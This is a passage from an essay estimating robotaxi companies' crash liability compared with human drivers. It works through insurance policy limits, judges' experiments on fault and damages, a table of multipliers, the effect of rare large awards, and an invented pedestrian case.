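Suppose 100 people are injured in crashes. Ninety have losses of $20,000 each, nine have losses of $200,000 each, and one has losses of $3 million. The drivers who hit them each have a $100,000 insurance limit and no other money worth pursuing. The insurers pay $2.8 million, or $28,000 per person, which is close to the actual average of $29,100 in 2025. A company that owed the full losses would pay $6.6 million, or $66,000 per person. The average payment would be about 2.4 times as high, even if every juror treated the company like a driver.

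Victims, health insurers and taxpayers already bear the other $3.8 million, so part of what a robotaxi company pays is a cost that drivers never paid.

### What invented cases leave out

Participants in these experiments answer after reading a short description, whereas a real jury sees the video, hears both sides' experts and has to agree on a verdict. Of the 436 judges asked about damages, 97 gave no figure, and many wrote that they needed more information. At trial, companies would argue that their cars prevent injuries, though Rachlinski and Wistrich doubt this would persuade many judges.

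The judges answered between 2017 and 2021, when few of them could have ridden in a robotaxi. Familiarity may have softened their attitudes since then, or hardened them in San Francisco, where people have watched the cars block traffic.

Nearly all real claims end in a settlement. When a claim is small, an adjuster has little reason to add 29% because the car was driverless. When it is large, both sides are guessing what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes probably affect payments for severe injuries most. Experiments also cannot show how many victims will hire a lawyer once they learn the other side is a rich company.

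### A rough total

These estimates can still go into the formula, but the result is not a forecast. The table starts with what human drivers pay per mile and applies each change in turn.

| Change | Multiplier | Company's cost as a share of drivers' |
|---|---|---|
| 82% fewer injury crashes (Waymo) | 0.18 | 18% |
| Company pays in more of its crashes (judges' fault experiment) | 1.31 | 24% |
| Larger awards (judges' damages experiment) | 1.29 | 30% |
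| No policy limit (invented example of 100 injuries) | 2.36 | 72% |

On these assumptions, a company with Waymo's record pays about a quarter less than human drivers do. The last line raises the cost more than both of the judges' experiments together. The estimate may be too high, because the Swiss Re study shows no rise in the share of crashes that lead to claims, and the judges' larger awards covered only pain and suffering. Waymo's injury crashes are also milder. About 1 in 60 involved a serious injury, against about 1 in 18 for human drivers, although Waymo's figure rests on only three serious-injury crashes. The estimate may be too low because it leaves out punitive damages, defense costs and any extra harshness toward defendants because they are companies.

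The same multipliers raise the cost per crash about fourfold, so a company pays less than drivers do only if its cars reduce injury crashes by more than about 75%. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers, the threshold Mark Geistfeld proposes for a safe design, would cost its company about twice what human drivers pay. Marchant and Bazzi concluded in 2020 that manufacturers were right to worry about liability. Waymo now has less reason to worry than a new company whose cars are only somewhat safer than human drivers.

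### Many small bills become one large one

A robotaxi company's bill for crashes goes up even when the total falls, because the company used to pay nothing. Suppose a million motorists in one city each pay $500 a year toward the harm that drivers cause, or $500 million in total. A robotaxi company then takes over half the driving, at 72% of the cost per mile. The motorists now pay $250 million and the company pays $180 million, so the total falls by $70 million a year to $430 million.

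Few people notice the original $500 million because each motorist sees only a premium, but everybody can see the $180 million in one company's accounts. That visibility makes the argument that liability will delay safer cars sound stronger than the total cost would justify.

Smith points out that motorists, victims and the public already pay for crashes, and that selling rides instead of cars gives a company a convenient way to pass its share on to customers. American auto liability losses from 2015 to 2024 were about $1.3 trillion over some 32 trillion miles of driving, which comes to about 4 cents a mile, or 20 cents for a five-mile ride. Losses per mile are higher in cities, but even three times the national average would add only 60 cents to the fare for that ride.

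The cost of a rare, very expensive crash is harder to pass on. A national car insurer collects premiums on millions of vehicles, so one such crash barely changes its results. At 4 cents a mile, human drivers' liability for all the miles in Waymo's 2026 analysis would have been about $11 million. Cruise reportedly paid one pedestrian $8 million or more, which would be most of that amount. An award as large as the one in *Benavides* would equal human drivers' liability for about 6 billion miles. One case could make a fleet with an excellent safety record pay more per mile than human drivers for several years.

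A small operator may not survive such a case, which gives the biggest companies an advantage unrelated to how well their cars drive.

### The invented crash

Suppose the pedestrian proves that the robotaxi's software was defective, and the jurors decide as the judges in the experiments did. They might put 21% of the fault on her instead of 30%, and raise her award for pain and suffering by 29%, from $300,000 to about $387,000. She would then collect about $543,000 instead of $420,000.

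A careful motorist who hit her would owe nothing, so her case counts entirely against the company in any comparison with human drivers. At 4 cents a mile, human drivers' liability costs $420,000 over about 10 million miles. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars about 7.
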